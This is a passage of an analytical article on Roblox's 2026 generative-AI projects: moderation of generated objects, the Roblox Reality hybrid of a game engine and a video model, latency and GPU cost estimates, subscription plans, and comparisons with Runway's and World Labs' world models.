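A filter for names would have let through "woman in a glowing cave", the prompt behind February's *Clair Obscur* lookalike. A filter that checks one object at a time may also miss objects that are harmless on their own but not together, such as two plain grey towers and a plane. PCGamesN saw a player claim to have generated the Twin Towers within a day or so of the launch.

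During the test, games made with Build that passed Roblox's safety checks were open only to players aged 16 and over, and Roblox required a longer review before adding any to its Roblox Select catalogue. A ten-year-old in New Zealand could therefore publish a game that other ten-year-olds could not yet play. This is a sensible precaution because Roblox has to check whole games, and their rules and dialogue can cause harm that a check of the scenery would miss.

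Procedural Models contain code that runs when a creator changes a setting, so Roblox restricts the scripts in models from its Creator Store. These scripts can build their own object but can't alter the rest of the game, read its saved data or contact outside websites.

Volume may be the greatest difficulty for moderation. In April, GamesHub's *Roblox Is Building AI Assistant Tools and Procedural Creation Systems* noted that Roblox had not publicly explained how its moderation would cope with many more generated objects. Roblox has published no figures on how often its filters miss something or block a harmless request. Objects are easier to check than video generated in real time, because the program can inspect a car before anyone sees it, and a few more seconds hardly matter when generation takes 20 to 40. A video model running at 16 frames per second produces 960 new pictures a minute,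 any of which might contain something unsuitable for a child.

### Built worlds and dreamed worlds

Objects are much easier to edit than the dreaming model's output. A creator can enlarge the sports car's front left wheel without changing anything else, but a typed request to the dreaming model might also alter the rest of the car or the road.

Objects also last longer than they do in most video models, which use only their recent frames, because the engine keeps a record of each object. That record lets several players share the same objects. Creators can save anything they generate in Studio as part of the game.

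The dreaming model could show a much wider range of things, such as the tsunami in the Viking clip. With Body-1, a player who asked for a tsunami would get a motionless model of a wave, and somebody would still have to program the flood. Generated objects must also be simple enough for a cheap phone to draw, which limits how realistic they can look. Roblox Reality, announced in April 2026, addresses this limit by having a video model repaint the engine's picture.

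## April 2026: the engine keeps the world and the model paints it

On 29 April 2026, twelve weeks after the clips, Roblox announced Roblox Reality, a design in which the game engine keeps the world's state and a video model adds realistic pixels. In February, Roblox had called real-time dreaming its North Star in press material. Now David Baszucki, the chief executive, criticized today's world models on X, writing that interactions with them were "essentially real-time dreams" (7xs reproduced the post). Engineering chief Anupam Singh wrote in the announcement that current video world models were "guided dreams" that were "fleeting and incredibly lonely".

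In the February clips the video model generated the whole world, while in Roblox Reality it only does the last step of drawing one. The change was still smaller than the wording suggests. Baszucki had already predicted in February that several systems would be combined, and the announcement did not cancel real-time dreaming.

### Roblox's case against pure world models

Roblox argued that a video model without an engine falls short in memory, rules, player input, multiplayer and creator control, though some of these objections are much stronger than others.

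Roblox distinguished between staying coherent during a session and remembering the world from one session to the next. Research supports the complaint about coherence, since most of the 23 video generators that Lu and colleagues tested failed to show what had changed while the camera was turned away. But companies are working on this, and World Labs says the world of its RTFM model "doesn't disappear when you turn your back". Remembering what a player changed is harder than keeping the scenery in place, and saving those changes for days also requires storage. An engine can save a crate's new position as three numbers. If a model had to save its video history instead, at about 100,000 numbers per frame, ten minutes at 16 frames per second would take 960 million numbers. Compression would reduce that a great deal, but the total would still be far more than three.

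Rules need to work the same way every time. Roblox gave the example of a Formula 1 game set in Monaco, with exact scoring and penalties. Suppose a race contains 200 moments when a rule might apply, such as a car reaching the edge of the track, and a video model handles each one correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance of a race without a mistake is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

A script that compares the car's position with the edge of the track gives the same result every time. This is a good reason to keep the rules outside the video model, but a weaker reason to use Roblox's engine, because a much smaller program could do the same job, as in *Programmable World Model*.

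Roblox's claim about input is the least convincing. It wrote that video world models "lack user input control data" and that this is why they are no fun to play. But GameNGen and Oasis both responded to key presses in 2024, and Roblox had described its own February model as action conditioned. WHAMM, a model from Microsoft Research, responds to a keyboard or controller and generates more than ten frames per second. Roblox would have been right to say only that precise control is hard to learn from online video without recorded key presses. It cited no tests with players to show that a lack of input data is why the models are no fun, and a world with perfect controls could still be dull if it had no goals.

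Roblox's argument about multiplayer is stronger. A video of 500 people does not contain 500 characters with their own positions and intentions, which a game needs for players to meet, trade or fight. Roblox also lists a "living crowd" among the things video models do well, which can be consistent with this argument if the crowd is only scenery. Spectators at Monaco can wave their flags without the server tracking them. But if one of them throws a bottle onto the track, the engine must keep a record of it so that every driver sees the same bottle in the same place.

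Creators' control over a game depends partly on being able to test changes. ByteByteGo explains that with ordinary code, a creator can change one rule, run the game and check the result. The creator of the racing game could cut a penalty from ten seconds to five without changing anything else. A trained network has no single number for the penalty that a creator could change. The hybrid design solves this problem for rules, but it gives creators less exact control over how their games look, because a model now generates the picture. Singh told ByteByteGo's interviewer that Roblox had not yet decided how creators would direct the model. However, *Roblox Reality brings greater realism to Roblox graphics* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that in September he changed the weather in a running game without touching its code or objects.

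Roblox also objected in its announcement that video world models are expensive to run and cannot yet deliver high resolution at 60 frames per second. The same objection applies to Roblox Reality, whose video model has to produce just as many pixels. ByteByteGo calls the hybrid "cheaper than either extreme" but gives no figures. The hybrid could well be cheaper than an engine that calculates every raindrop, but it would be cheaper than a pure video model only if it saved more on the network than it spent on the engine. That is possible if repainting a picture takes a much smaller network than inventing one, but Roblox has not published a comparison.

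Roblox also had a commercial reason to conclude that world models need an engine. It has spent almost 20 years building its own, and its shares had fallen 13 percent in a day in January because investors feared that world models would make engines unnecessary. But Google lists several of the same problems among Genie 3's limits. Nvidia (2026) had also argued in March that game pixels must be predictable and follow the developer's 3D world, although it was selling a product based on that idea. The evidence shows that a game needs a reliable record and fixed rules, but a company without an engine could build a small program to keep both, or try to give its video model a better memory.

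### What players share and what may differ

In Roblox's design, the server holds everything players must agree on, including their positions, the cars, the buildings and the materials of objects. The engine also calculates the main movements, which for a car include its location, its speed and the motion of its wheels, shock absorbers and steering. The video model, called the Super Upsampler, improves the textures and lighting and adds details such as beads of water running along the windscreen and leaves fluttering as the car passes.

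Each player gets a separate video stream, so the added details can differ between players. Roblox's examples of details that can differ are rusty cans, flocks of birds, cloud shapes, grass and grains of sand, but it also lists birds among the things that must be the same for everyone. This may be an oversight, but birds are hard to classify because their importance depends on the game. Two players in a racing game might never notice that they see different flocks overhead, but if players compete to photograph wildlife, the creator would have to put the birds in the data model.

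Differences in grass height could cause more trouble. If the model paints tall grass on the screen of a player hiding in a field but short grass on the opponent's, the opponent has a clear shot at someone who thinks they are hidden. A creator could prevent this by storing the grass height as a shared fact, but would first have to realise that it matters.

The engine has no record of a can that only the model has painted, so a player's car would drive straight through it unless the video model invents a can that bounces away. Even then, the other players would see no can move. According to ByteByteGo, the look of the world exists only in the video model's latents, which the model regenerates continuously and never needs to save. A painted can may therefore disappear when the player looks away, for the same reason the crate did in a pure video model. The disappearance matters less here because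 the engine still has the road, the car and the score.

### One frame of a driving game

Roblox's announcement only outlines how the engine guides the model. The Super Upsampler receives rendered video, 3D spatial data and information from the data model. ByteByteGo's interview article follows a single frame of a driving game in much more detail and is the source for the rest of this account of the model's inputs. The article doesn't attribute each technical step to Singh, and at one point it offers two alternatives, so it may partly describe common methods in the field rather than Roblox's final choices.

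Suppose a player is driving a metal sports car at 40 metres per second in light rain. The server calculates the car's official position, while the player's device runs its own quick simulation to predict it. At 60 frames per second, the car moves about 67 centimetres between frames.

The engine then renders a complete picture, with the car, the road and the barriers in the right places but with simple textures and lighting. In August Roblox showed SLIM, a system that simplifies large scenes for this kind of rendering. It cuts a scene of 59 million triangles to 4.7 million on a desktop computer and 1.1 million on a phone. Roblox has not said whether Roblox Reality uses SLIM, though the April design includes cloud systems that choose how much detail each object needs.

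Along with the plain picture, the engine produces a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. This helps the model tell a small car nearby from a large one far away. Both inputs have a value for every point in the picture, so the program can line them up with the frame that the model is about to generate. One method is to join them to the model's input. If the noisy latent has 16 numbers for each block of the picture, and the compressed versions of the plain frame and depth map have 16 each, the network receives

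16 + 16 + 16 = 48 numbers per block

In the other method, called a ControlNet, a second network processes the plain frame and the depth map and adds its results to the main network's intermediate values. With either method, the part of the network that paints the bonnet has the bonnet's rough colour and distance at the same spot.

The weather needs no map, because the same rain falls over the whole scene. The program turns settings such as "midday" and "light rain" into two numbers, a and b, for each feature that the network calculates. It then changes the feature's value x everywhere in the frame:

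new value = a × x + b

This is called modulation. If one feature roughly measured how shiny a surface looks, light rain might raise it across the whole road. Diffusion models commonly use the same method to adjust the network for how much noise is left in the picture.

The remaining information describes individual objects. ByteByteGo's example is a metal sports car at position (120, 0, 48) moving at 40 metres per second. The network receives these descriptions through cross-attention, the same way it receives the words of a prompt. A token on the car's door can give the word "metal" a large weight and produce a sharp reflection, while a token on the road gives it little weight. The network has to match each description to the right pixels. When two similar cars are in view, their positions in the game world help only if the network also has the camera's position or has learned to infer it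 from the picture.

A large scene has too many objects to describe them all. The demonstration scene in Makeev's graphics talk had about 172,000 data model entries, which at 20 tokens each would take about 3.4 million tokens per frame. A retrieval step therefore selects the objects that matter for the current picture. Describing 50 objects would take only 1,000 tokens. Choosing the right objects is harder than checking what is on screen, because a lorry behind the camera may appear in the sports car's mirror, and a building outside the picture may cast a shadow across the road.

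The model generates the final frame from these inputs, including the gloss on the wet paint and the spray behind the tyres. Roblox then sends the frame to the player's device as video.

The inputs make the model much more likely to paint the car in the right place, but it can still get an edge wrong, so ByteByteGo's phrase "without ever moving the car" describes the goal rather than a guaranteed result. A beautiful picture can also mislead the player. Suppose a creator has built a tree with a square trunk, as many Roblox creators do, and the model paints a round one. The engine still uses the square trunk for collisions, so the car could hit a corner that the player cannot see. If the model kept the trunk square, it would avoid this problem, but the picture would look less realistic.

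The model also needs its own earlier frames. The data model can specify that the car has four doors, but it doesn't contain every scratch or reflection, and these should not change from one moment to the next. Roblox wants the model to use what it generated as much as ten minutes earlier. At 60 frames per second, that is 36,000 frames, far too many to store in full. This is one reason Roblox stresses compressing the key-value cache, which holds the stored results from earlier frames.

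### The game cartridge harness

Roblox credits Alberto Hojel, the founder of Lucid, with inventing a "game cartridge harness" that connects a video world model to the fixed logic of an engine. Roblox hasn't explained the name, but it probably refers to old game consoles, which played a different game with each cartridge. The video model would presumably be the console, and each creator's game would be a cartridge that supplies the rules the model has to follow.

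According to ByteByteGo, the harness also feeds the player's key presses, usually W, A, S and D for movement, to the model. Pressing W therefore affects the generated view directly as well as moving the character inside the engine. The February model also took the player's actions as input, but it had no separate engine to determine their results.

The model now gets information about movement from both the player's keys and the engine's picture, and the two can conflict. If the player holds down W while the car is pressed against a wall, the key would normally move the view forward, but the engine's picture stays still. The model has to follow the engine, or the player will see the car pass through the wall. Training on many examples of keys that have no effect can encourage this, and Roblox could easily produce such examples by recording its own games.

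It is less clear why the model needs the keys when the engine already supplies the new camera view. One possible reason is speed, since the model might start to generate a forward movement before the server's result arrives, then correct the picture if the car has hit something. Roblox has not said that the model does this and has published no technical description of the harness.

### Four panels, one of them a mock-up

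Roblox illustrated its design with videos of several games, including *Grow a Garden* and *Summon Heroes*. Each video had four panels. The first showed the game as Roblox drew it at the time, and the second represented the 3D data that could guide the model. The third showed output from Roblox's lab video model, which did not yet run in real time. The fourth was a mock-up of the product Roblox hoped to build.

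Palumbo, in *Roblox Reality Is a DLSS 5-Like AI Powered Photorealistic Model*, reproduced the panels with their labels, and the lower two read "Super Upsampler lab results" and "Super Upsampler vision." The labels were accurate, but a casual viewer would naturally compare the ordinary game with the most attractive picture. Only the lab results panel shows what the model could do in April. Windows Central's *Roblox’s new Reality mode shows how far NVIDIA’s DLSS 5 AI upscaling* noted that the team had not yet achieved the result it wanted.

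The April model did a different job from the February dreaming model, which Roblox said ran in real time. It may also have worked at a higher resolution, so it was not necessarily a step backwards. Roblox didn't give the April model's resolution or speed.

Roblox expected to release an early version of Roblox Reality in late 2026 or early 2027. That timetable was loose, but Palumbo was wrong to write that the company had given none. Roblox also stressed that the system was experimental and a long-term vision, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox reveals hybrid architecture for photorealistic multiplayer worlds*.

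### How many more pixels

Roblox is aiming first for 2K resolution at 60 frames per second, and later for 4K. The only speed it has published for one of its own video models is the February figure, which GamesRadar+ quoted as 16 frames per second at 832 by 480 pixels.

"2K" has no single meaning, and Roblox has not given the exact resolution. The table assumes 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, the usual meaning among sellers of gaming monitors, and 3,840 by 2,160 for 4K.

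| | Pixels per frame | Pixels per second | Time per frame | Pixel rate compared with February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February model, 16 frames per second | 0.40 million | 6.4 million | 62.5 ms | 1 |
| 2K, 60 frames per second | 3.7 million | 221 million | 16.7 ms | 35 times |
| 4K, 60 frames per second | 8.3 million | 498 million | 16.7 ms | 78 times |

The cinema version of 2K, 2,048 by 1,080 pixels, would reduce the first target to about 21 times the February rate.

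To see how far that is, suppose the February model took 62.5 milliseconds to generate a frame and needed the same time for each pixel at any size. A 2K frame has 9.2 times as many pixels:

62.5 ms × 9.2 ≈ 577 ms

Roblox would have to get this down to 16.7 milliseconds. The gap could be larger, because the computation required for attention can grow faster than the number of pixels. If every token in a frame attends to every other one, 9.2 times as many tokens make about 85 times as many pairs. World Labs estimates that current video methods, applied straightforwardly, would need more than 100,000 tokens per second for interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second.

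Other factors could make the gap smaller. Stronger compression would reduce the number of tokens, and several chips could share the work on a frame. The Super Upsampler also starts with a picture that has the right shapes, so it may need fewer rounds of noise removal than a model that starts with only text. The February figure is a useful reference point, but it isn't enough to predict the speed of a model built for a different task.

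Nvidia's DLSS 5 is evidence that repainting game frames at this speed is possible, at least in an easier form. Nvidia announced it six weeks before Roblox Reality and released it in September with the basketball game *NBA 2K27*. It also adds realistic light and materials to an engine's frame, but it runs on the player's own graphics card, and Nvidia designed it to give the same output for the same input. Nvidia lists its inputs as a frame's colours and motion vectors, which record how far each point has moved since the last frame. In the spring, Palumbo considered access to 3D data the main difference in Roblox's design, but Peddie writes in *DLSS 5 moves AI into rendering* (2026) that games can also supply depth and surface directions to DLSS 5. TechSpot estimated that on an RTX 5090, a graphics card then selling for about $5,000, DLSS 5 added 7.9 milliseconds to each 4K frame and 3.6 milliseconds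 at 2,560 by 1,440. A later model nearly doubled the speed, according to TechSpot's *DLSS 5 Just Got a Lot Faster, but Is It Worth Using?*. One chip can therefore repaint 60 4K frames per second. However, DLSS 5 leaves basic shapes basic, while Roblox wants to turn blocky scenes into photorealistic ones with moving leaves and water, which probably takes a larger and slower network.

### Five seconds and 30 milliseconds

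A game can have a high frame rate and still respond slowly. A generator that takes five seconds to make a clip of 300 frames averages 60 frames per second, which is Roblox's target, but a player who pressed a key would wait at least five seconds to see any effect.

ByteByteGo describes Roblox's task as reducing roughly five seconds to about 30 milliseconds. Roblox's main method is Self Forcing, which it gained by buying Morpheus AI in June. It is also making its models smaller and placing GPUs close to the game servers.

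The article uses 30 milliseconds both for how quickly a game should respond and for how often it needs a new frame, which are very different standards. A new frame every 30 milliseconds gives 33 frames per second, about half of Roblox's target. A total delay of 30 milliseconds between a key press and its result on the screen would be extremely ambitious for a game that runs in a data centre.

Suppose a signal takes 8 milliseconds to reach the data centre and the video takes another 8 to come back. If the model finishes a frame in the 16.7 milliseconds that 60 frames per second allows, the total is

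8 + 16.7 + 8 = 32.7 ms

This is already over 30, which leaves no time for the engine to update the world and draw the plain frame, for the system to compress the video, or for the player's device to display it. Splitting these steps between machines would not shorten the delay.

An ordinary Roblox game avoids much of this delay because the player's device draws the picture. When the player turns the camera, the device can show the new view without waiting for a data centre. Palumbo thought the extra delay was unlikely to bother Roblox's casual audience. That may be true for someone tending a garden, but players timing a jump between two moving platforms would probably notice.

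Roblox's possible remedy is to draw the player's own character on the device and place it on top of the streamed video. The character could then start to jump at once, but its shadow and its reflection in a puddle would still come from the data centre and might arrive slightly late. The device would also have to draw a character realistic enough to match the photorealistic video. This method can't hide the delay when the player turns the camera, because the whole background has to change.

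### The cost of a GPU for each player

Roblox says its design will let creators make photorealistic games without higher development costs. In a post quoted in PCGamesN's *Roblox is "democratizing creation" with its new AI upscaling tech*, Baszucki predicted that three people could build a "photorealistic masterpiece in a single week". The Super Upsampler could save such a team a lot of work on textures and lighting, but a week would still leave them very little time to invent the story, build the levels and test the rules.

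Players would not need powerful devices either, since a cheap phone can show streamed video. Most of the cost would move to Roblox, which plans to run the model on Nvidia's H200 or B200 data-centre GPUs. These would sit in or near the more than two dozen data centres that already host Roblox games.

The cost for each hour of play depends mainly on how many people can share a chip:

cost per player-hour = cost of one GPU for an hour ÷ players per GPU

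Roblox has published neither number, but if an H200 costs $3 an hour to run, including its purchase price and electricity, and serves one player, it would cost about 47 times what an average hour of play brought in at the end of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Roblox took in $2.22 billion from 35 billion hours of play, or about 6.3 cents an hour. If players spent only 1 percent of that time in such games, the chips would cost about $1.05 billion a quarter, nearly half of what players spent on Roblox. That money also has to cover payments to creators, app store fees and the company's other expenses.

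To bring the cost down to 6.3 cents, each chip would have to serve about 47 players. At 60 frames per second, it would then have about a third of a millisecond for each player's frame:

16.7 ms ÷ 47 ≈ 0.36 ms

Processing several players' frames together, using cheaper chips or lowering the frame rate could help. Roblox could also charge extra for realistic graphics or offer them only in some games, so the average hour of play is not a strict limit. But demand is uneven. ByteByteGo reports that a game can grow from 3 million to 22 million players in a few weeks. Chips that Roblox keeps ready for such a surge cost money while idle.

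In the April announcement, Roblox acknowledged the high computing cost and said it was working on ways to serve millions of players at the same time.

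## June to December 2026: Roblox's progress and the rival models

After the April announcement, Roblox worked on making the video model in Roblox Reality fast enough to use. It bought a research start-up in June and demonstrated the system at its developer conference in September, but by early December there was no sign that players could try it. Meanwhile, other companies kept building worlds generated entirely by a video model. In September Runway, an American company known for its video generators, showed one that does much of what Roblox had wanted from real-time dreaming.

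### The purchase of Morpheus AI

In June Roblox bought the team and technology of Morpheus AI, which Xun Huang had founded after inventing Self Forcing. Roblox listed latency, consistency and quality as the main hurdles for interactive AI, and Morpheus AI's work applies mostly to the first two. Self Forcing shortens the wait for each frame, and the start-up had also worked on long context, a model's ability to use video from much earlier in a session.

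Huang and colleagues had already published Self Forcing, so Roblox didn't need to buy a company to use it. But the published version trained a small model on five-second clips, while Roblox wants 4K video at 60 frames per second and a memory of about ten minutes. At the rate of 100,000 tokens per second estimated in World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), ten minutes of such video would come to

100,000 × 600 = 60 million tokens

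An hour or more of interactive video would need a context of well over 100 million tokens, and World Labs considered that neither feasible nor affordable on the computers of October 2025. Roblox's model can manage with less because it only has to remember what it has drawn, such as a stain on a wall. It still has to compress that memory a great deal. Few people have experience with this, and their experience was probably worth more to Roblox than the published method.

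Before Roblox bought it, Morpheus AI was training a first-person video model to simulate real-world movement and physics without an engine. Roblox wrote that this goal "finds its ultimate realization in Roblox Reality", but it gave the team a narrower goal, because the engine now handles most of the movement and physics.

### Northern Lights over a game

On 11 September, at the Roblox Developers Conference, engineering chief Anupam Singh switched on Roblox Reality in a game and added the Northern Lights to its sky. Takahashi, who covered the event, reported that nothing else in the game changed. Singh also made the weather sunny and showed water dripping from the cabins of a Ferris wheel. When someone walked through a puddle, the water parted.

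Singh said that water was hard to create and that the change from droplets to fog was harder still. This is a good test of the design because the engine needs to track only the positions of the wheel and the walker. The model has to infer that water collects on a cabin roof, runs to the edge and falls, and that the drops should start from a new place as the wheel turns.

The demonstration was probably live. After changing the weather, Singh said "I can continue playing the game" and described moving up and down and turning around. But Takahashi does not explicitly say that the audience was watching live play, and gives no resolution, frame rate or hardware. Roblox's lab model did not run in real time in April, so a live demonstration would be clear progress. The model could still have run at 16 frames per second, like the February model, or used several expensive chips for one player, so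 the account doesn't show how close Roblox is to its target of 2K at 60 frames per second.

Singh used a reference image rather than a typed prompt to make the game sunny. Takahashi doesn't specify what produced the Northern Lights. An image gives a creator more exact control over a look than text does, since "sunny" could mean a white beach at noon or a low winter sun through trees. But an image may also add things the creator didn't ask for. If the picture of a sunny day contains a lake, the model has to copy the light without adding the lake.

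Singh said that the mountains and clouds changed along with the weather. Changing the clouds causes no trouble, because players can't touch them in most games. Mountains that players can climb raise the same problem as the square tree trunk, since the slope players see has to match the one in the engine. The medieval game has this problem too, because a plain box can look like a castle tower but still have no door or staircase.

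### What became of the tsunami and the boat

In February, a person typed a prompt and a boat appeared beside the Viking. The September system could not do this by itself, because a boat drawn only by the video model would have no seat, no weight and no position that other players could see. Somebody would first have to put a boat into the engine, perhaps with 4D generation, and the model could then make the planks look wet and add reflections.

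The tsunami would be harder. The model might generate a realistic wave, but the houses would still be standing in the data model, and a character could walk through the water without resistance. Rain poses the same problem on a smaller scale. In a racing game, the road would look slippery, but the tyres would grip as well as before unless the creator also changed the rule for grip.

In exchange, the September game's scores, doors and other players did not depend on the images the model generated, so Singh could change the weather back without losing anything.

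Singh expected Roblox Reality to let both "players and creators" change environments, which could bring them into conflict. If a creator built a horror game that depended on thick fog, a player who switched to sunshine would spoil the mood and see the monster coming. In a shooting game, that player would have an unfair advantage over everyone still in the fog. Singh had told GamesBeat in May that "the agency lies with the creators", which would require Roblox to let creators stop players from changing the weather.

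### A subscription for players

David Baszucki, the chief executive, told investors on 30 April that Roblox Reality would not be free. Singh later told GamesBeat, without giving a price, that players who want the realistic graphics will pay a subscription, which will help cover server costs. Everyone else will see the ordinary graphics, and creators will pay nothing extra.

This plan fits the costs better than free access would, because each new user of the video model adds to the load on Roblox's GPUs. Roblox's reported hours for the last quarter of 2025 work out at about 2.6 a day for each daily user, or about 80 a month for someone who plays every day. With the same assumed cost of $3 an hour for a GPU, the monthly cost of serving that person is

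80 × $3 ÷ players per GPU

| Players sharing one GPU | GPU cost per subscriber each month |
|---|---|
| 1 | $240 |
| 10 | $24 |
| 47 | $5 |

Roblox would probably need to serve at least ten players per chip to offer a price many families would accept. A flat subscription also attracts heavy users. Someone who leaves a garden growing on screen all afternoon costs Roblox as much as someone who is racing, unless Roblox limits hours or stops the video when nobody is playing.

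The total would be large even with few subscribers. One percent of the record 45 million people on Roblox at once is 450,000. At ten players per chip, they would need 45,000 chips, and keeping these available for a whole quarter would cost

45,000 × $3 × 24 × 92 ≈ $298 million

Roblox's free cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 was $364 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). The subscriptions would also bring in money, and Roblox could rent fewer chips at quiet times. But the company has less room for an expensive mistake than a year earlier, because bookings fell 12 percent in the third quarter and Roblox expected them to fall 10 to 15 percent in the fourth.

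A subscription also affects what creators can build. Many players will see the ordinary graphics, so creators can't put anything important only in the version the video model draws. In a detective game, for example, if the model drew a muddy footprint as a clue, only paying players would see it. Creators will have to make each game work with the ordinary graphics first, and most of the audience will judge it by those.

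The other difficulty is that many children would have to ask a parent to pay for the subscription. It could therefore sell best among adults, the group Roblox most wants to attract.

### Do Roblox players want realism?

Some creators and observers of the Roblox community told the company in April that it had misunderstood its own culture. They argued that most players and creators seem to prefer blocky, cartoonish graphics. Singh acknowledged to GamesBeat that relatively few creators were making photorealistic games, but said that the audience was getting older and that Roblox Reality would let more creators gradually try realistic graphics.

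Singh also presented the video model as a way to save creators work. He said water, clouds and grass "are the things you sometimes spend too much time building". Roblox already handles servers, payments and much of the safety work for its creators, and he wanted it to take over this work too.

Roblox's own record supports the critics. *Steal a Brainrot* and *Grow a Garden* drove its rapid growth in 2025 without photorealistic graphics. *Grow a Garden*, which Roblox repainted in its April videos, had already attracted a huge audience with its original look. Simple graphics also help players see at a glance which objects matter, and they let a child build something that doesn't look out of place.

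But these hits show what current players like, while Singh's argument is about people who don't yet play. Someone who has rejected Roblox because of its looks doesn't appear in its statistics. Mobilegamer.biz reports that Roblox plans to advertise more to attract players aged 18 and over. *Roblox makes a play for triple-A developers at RDC 2026* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company also announced tools at the September conference meant to attract makers of big-budget ("triple-A") games. Starting in the first half of 2027, Roblox expects to help creators publish their games on other platforms, where those games would compete directly with more realistic ones.

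Better graphics may not bring these people in. An adult trying Roblox for the first time may like how a game looks but find that it was made for ten-year-olds. The studios Roblox wants to attract already have artists and engines, so they may care more about audience size and their share of the money.

The subscription gives Roblox a fairly low-risk way to find out whether players want photorealism. If they prefer the blocks, they won't pay, and the ordinary version will still be there. The medieval picture from September suggests that the system can change more than the weather. Roblox could also train the model to produce other styles, such as watercolour or hand-drawn cartoon, which might suit its audience better than photorealism.

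Critics also worried about the use of AI itself. GamesBeat noticed that Roblox's April announcement did not contain the term "AI", even though a generative model draws every pixel the player sees. Singh said this was not intentional, but recognised that players were concerned about AI replacing developers' creativity. He argued that the video model has to get the state of the world from the engine, "so it can't change the world too much". This is true of a game's rules and layout, but the model does replace textures, so his argument is less reassuring to an artist who spent a month on the texture of a wall.

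### No sign of a release

In April Roblox promised an early version for late 2026 or early 2027. When the company reported its third-quarter results on 29 October, Baszucki talked a good deal about AI, but mainly as a way to make more games. In a statement quoted by Takahashi, he said distribution and safety matter most "when anyone can create a game". Mobilegamer.biz's summary of the shareholder letter lists 500,000 users for Build but does not mention Roblox Reality.

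There was no sign of a public version by early December, so the September demonstration remains the best public evidence of how well the system works. Roblox is not late, because its release window extends into 2027.

The future of real-time dreaming as a separate project is less clear. In June, Roblox described the work of the founders of Morpheus AI, Dynamics Lab and Lucid entirely in terms of Roblox Reality, and did not mention real-time dreaming. Dynamics Lab had built Mirage 2, the earlier product most similar to real-time dreaming. That would have been a natural place to mention a dreaming product if Roblox still wanted to release one soon.

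The February research most likely continues inside the hybrid system, because Roblox still needs a fast video model that responds to key presses and remembers what it has drawn. Roblox may also keep the original model for experiments. However, the release of Scene Generation gives the company less reason to finish the painting tool it described in February.

### Moderating a picture that nobody stores

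Roblox did not explain in April or June how it would moderate generated video for a young audience. The engine reduces the risk of unsuitable video, because a model that has to follow a plain picture of a garden is much less likely to generate something unrelated than one given only a prompt.

But the repainting can make a harmless scene disturbing. In an ordinary Roblox sword fight, a blocky figure falls over. A model could turn that figure into a realistic man with a realistic wound, though the game's code and objects stay the same. An age rating based on the ordinary version may then be too low for the repainted one. Roblox could require a separate rating or train the model to keep injuries mild.

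If players can supply their own reference images, Roblox needs to check those too. This is the easiest part, because Roblox can inspect a single picture before the model uses it. The resulting video is much harder to check.

Player complaints would be harder to investigate. When a player reports an offensive object in an ordinary game, a moderator can open the place and look at it. An image the model generates may be on one player's screen for a second and never appear again, and a moderator who visits the same spot will see a different picture. Roblox could store the last few minutes of each stream so that players can attach them to reports, but it would then hold video of what millions of children were doing.

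### Runway's desert

While Roblox moved the world's state into its engine, Runway continued to generate everything as video. On 3 September it presented GWM Worlds 2, which succeeded a model from the previous December. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a model that generates live 720p video at 24 frames per second, with sound.

In one clip, a player makes a survivor in a desert walk, jab with a spear, drink from a canteen and start to run. In another, someone acts as a director, typing instructions that make the campfire flare and the sunset fade into a starry night. Another clip combines the two, and the world changes around the survivor while the player keeps moving.

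This is close to the Dream Theater that Roblox had proposed in February, though with a single director rather than an audience.

Runway's model takes more structured input than a plain prompt. The user first supplies an opening picture and describes what should stay the same, including the place, its characters and the "laws" of the world. During play, the model receives a stream of events. Each event is a piece of text with a start and end time, addressed to one character or the whole scene, and several can overlap. A separate input specifies the camera's movement and rotation for every frame.

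In Runway's example, a street sweeper talks to a woman in a green trench coat on a wet pavement. The description covers how both characters look and sound. One of the laws is that leaves lie flat on the ground because gravity works as it does on Earth. The sweeper can keep sweeping while giving directions because speech and movement are separate events.

Typing is slow when a player needs to dodge something, so Runway lets people assign common actions to keys. A player could press one key to send the text "jabs with the spear". This method covers many more actions than a fixed set of controls, though the model must still have learned to show each one.

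With this structure, a creator could write that the crate in the yard is full of iron, which would help the model keep it in place when somebody pushes it. But a law in this system is still text that influences a picture. If a creator writes that a potion restores ten points of health and that a character with no health left dies, the model may show someone drinking and looking better, but it keeps no health total to add the ten points to. If a player pushes an empty crate across the yard, the stream of events can record the push but not where the crate stopped.

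To reach real-time speed, Runway used the same general approach as Self Forcing. It started with a model that used two-way attention, trained it on the new prompt format, and then trained it further to produce frames in order. Roblox bought a team with rare experience in this kind of conversion, but Runway has used the method too.

Runway says the new model has no preset session length, but its desert clips last only about 8 to 13 seconds. Like Roblox's February recordings, they are too short to show whether the picture decays or whether the campfire is still there after a long walk.

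### Roblox's dreaming model and its rivals

World Labs' RTFM model, from October 2025, lets people explore a scene generated from a single image, and anyone could try it in a browser. World Labs says users can interact with it for as long as they like and "the world will never be forgotten". This promise is easier to keep than it sounds because RTFM is for looking at a place where nothing moves. It needs a memory of the place's appearance, but no record of what people did there, such as opening a cupboard.

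World Labs' newer model, Atlas, can produce up to one minute of video at 1440p. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model assigns every input image a position in space and uses all the images to generate the view from a new camera position. The user sets the camera's path in advance, so Atlas is a tool for making video and 3D scenes rather than a game that responds to a player. World Labs offered early access on request.

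Atlas is also relevant to Roblox's February plan because it can turn images into explicit 3D output. World Labs says it does this better than models built only for that job. A generator that keeps a scene consistent from every angle would make it much easier to convert a dreamed world into a native Roblox one, though someone would still have to separate the objects and write their scripts.

The table compares these models with Roblox's February model and Google's Genie 3. The Google row gives Genie 3's figures from August 2025 and the terms of its public release as Project Genie in January 2026. A dash means there is no figure or the column does not apply.

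| Model | Resolution | Frames per second | Session length | Memory | Text changes during play | Several players | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox, real-time dreaming (February 2026) | 832 by 480 | 16 | – | – | Yes | One in the clips, with an audience planned | None |
| Google, Genie 3 and Project Genie | 720p | 24 | A few minutes, or 60 seconds in Project Genie | About one minute | Yes in Genie 3, no in Project Genie | One | Adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States |
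| Runway, GWM Worlds 2 (September 2026) | 720p | 24 | No preset limit | A fixed description and opening picture | Yes | A player and a director, with one view | Research preview |
| World Labs, RTFM (October 2025) | – | "Interactive", on one H100 | No limit | Persistent scene | No, exploration only | – | Browser demonstration |
| World Labs, Atlas (September 2026) | 1440p | – | Up to one minute of video | Images with positions in space | – | – | Early access on request |

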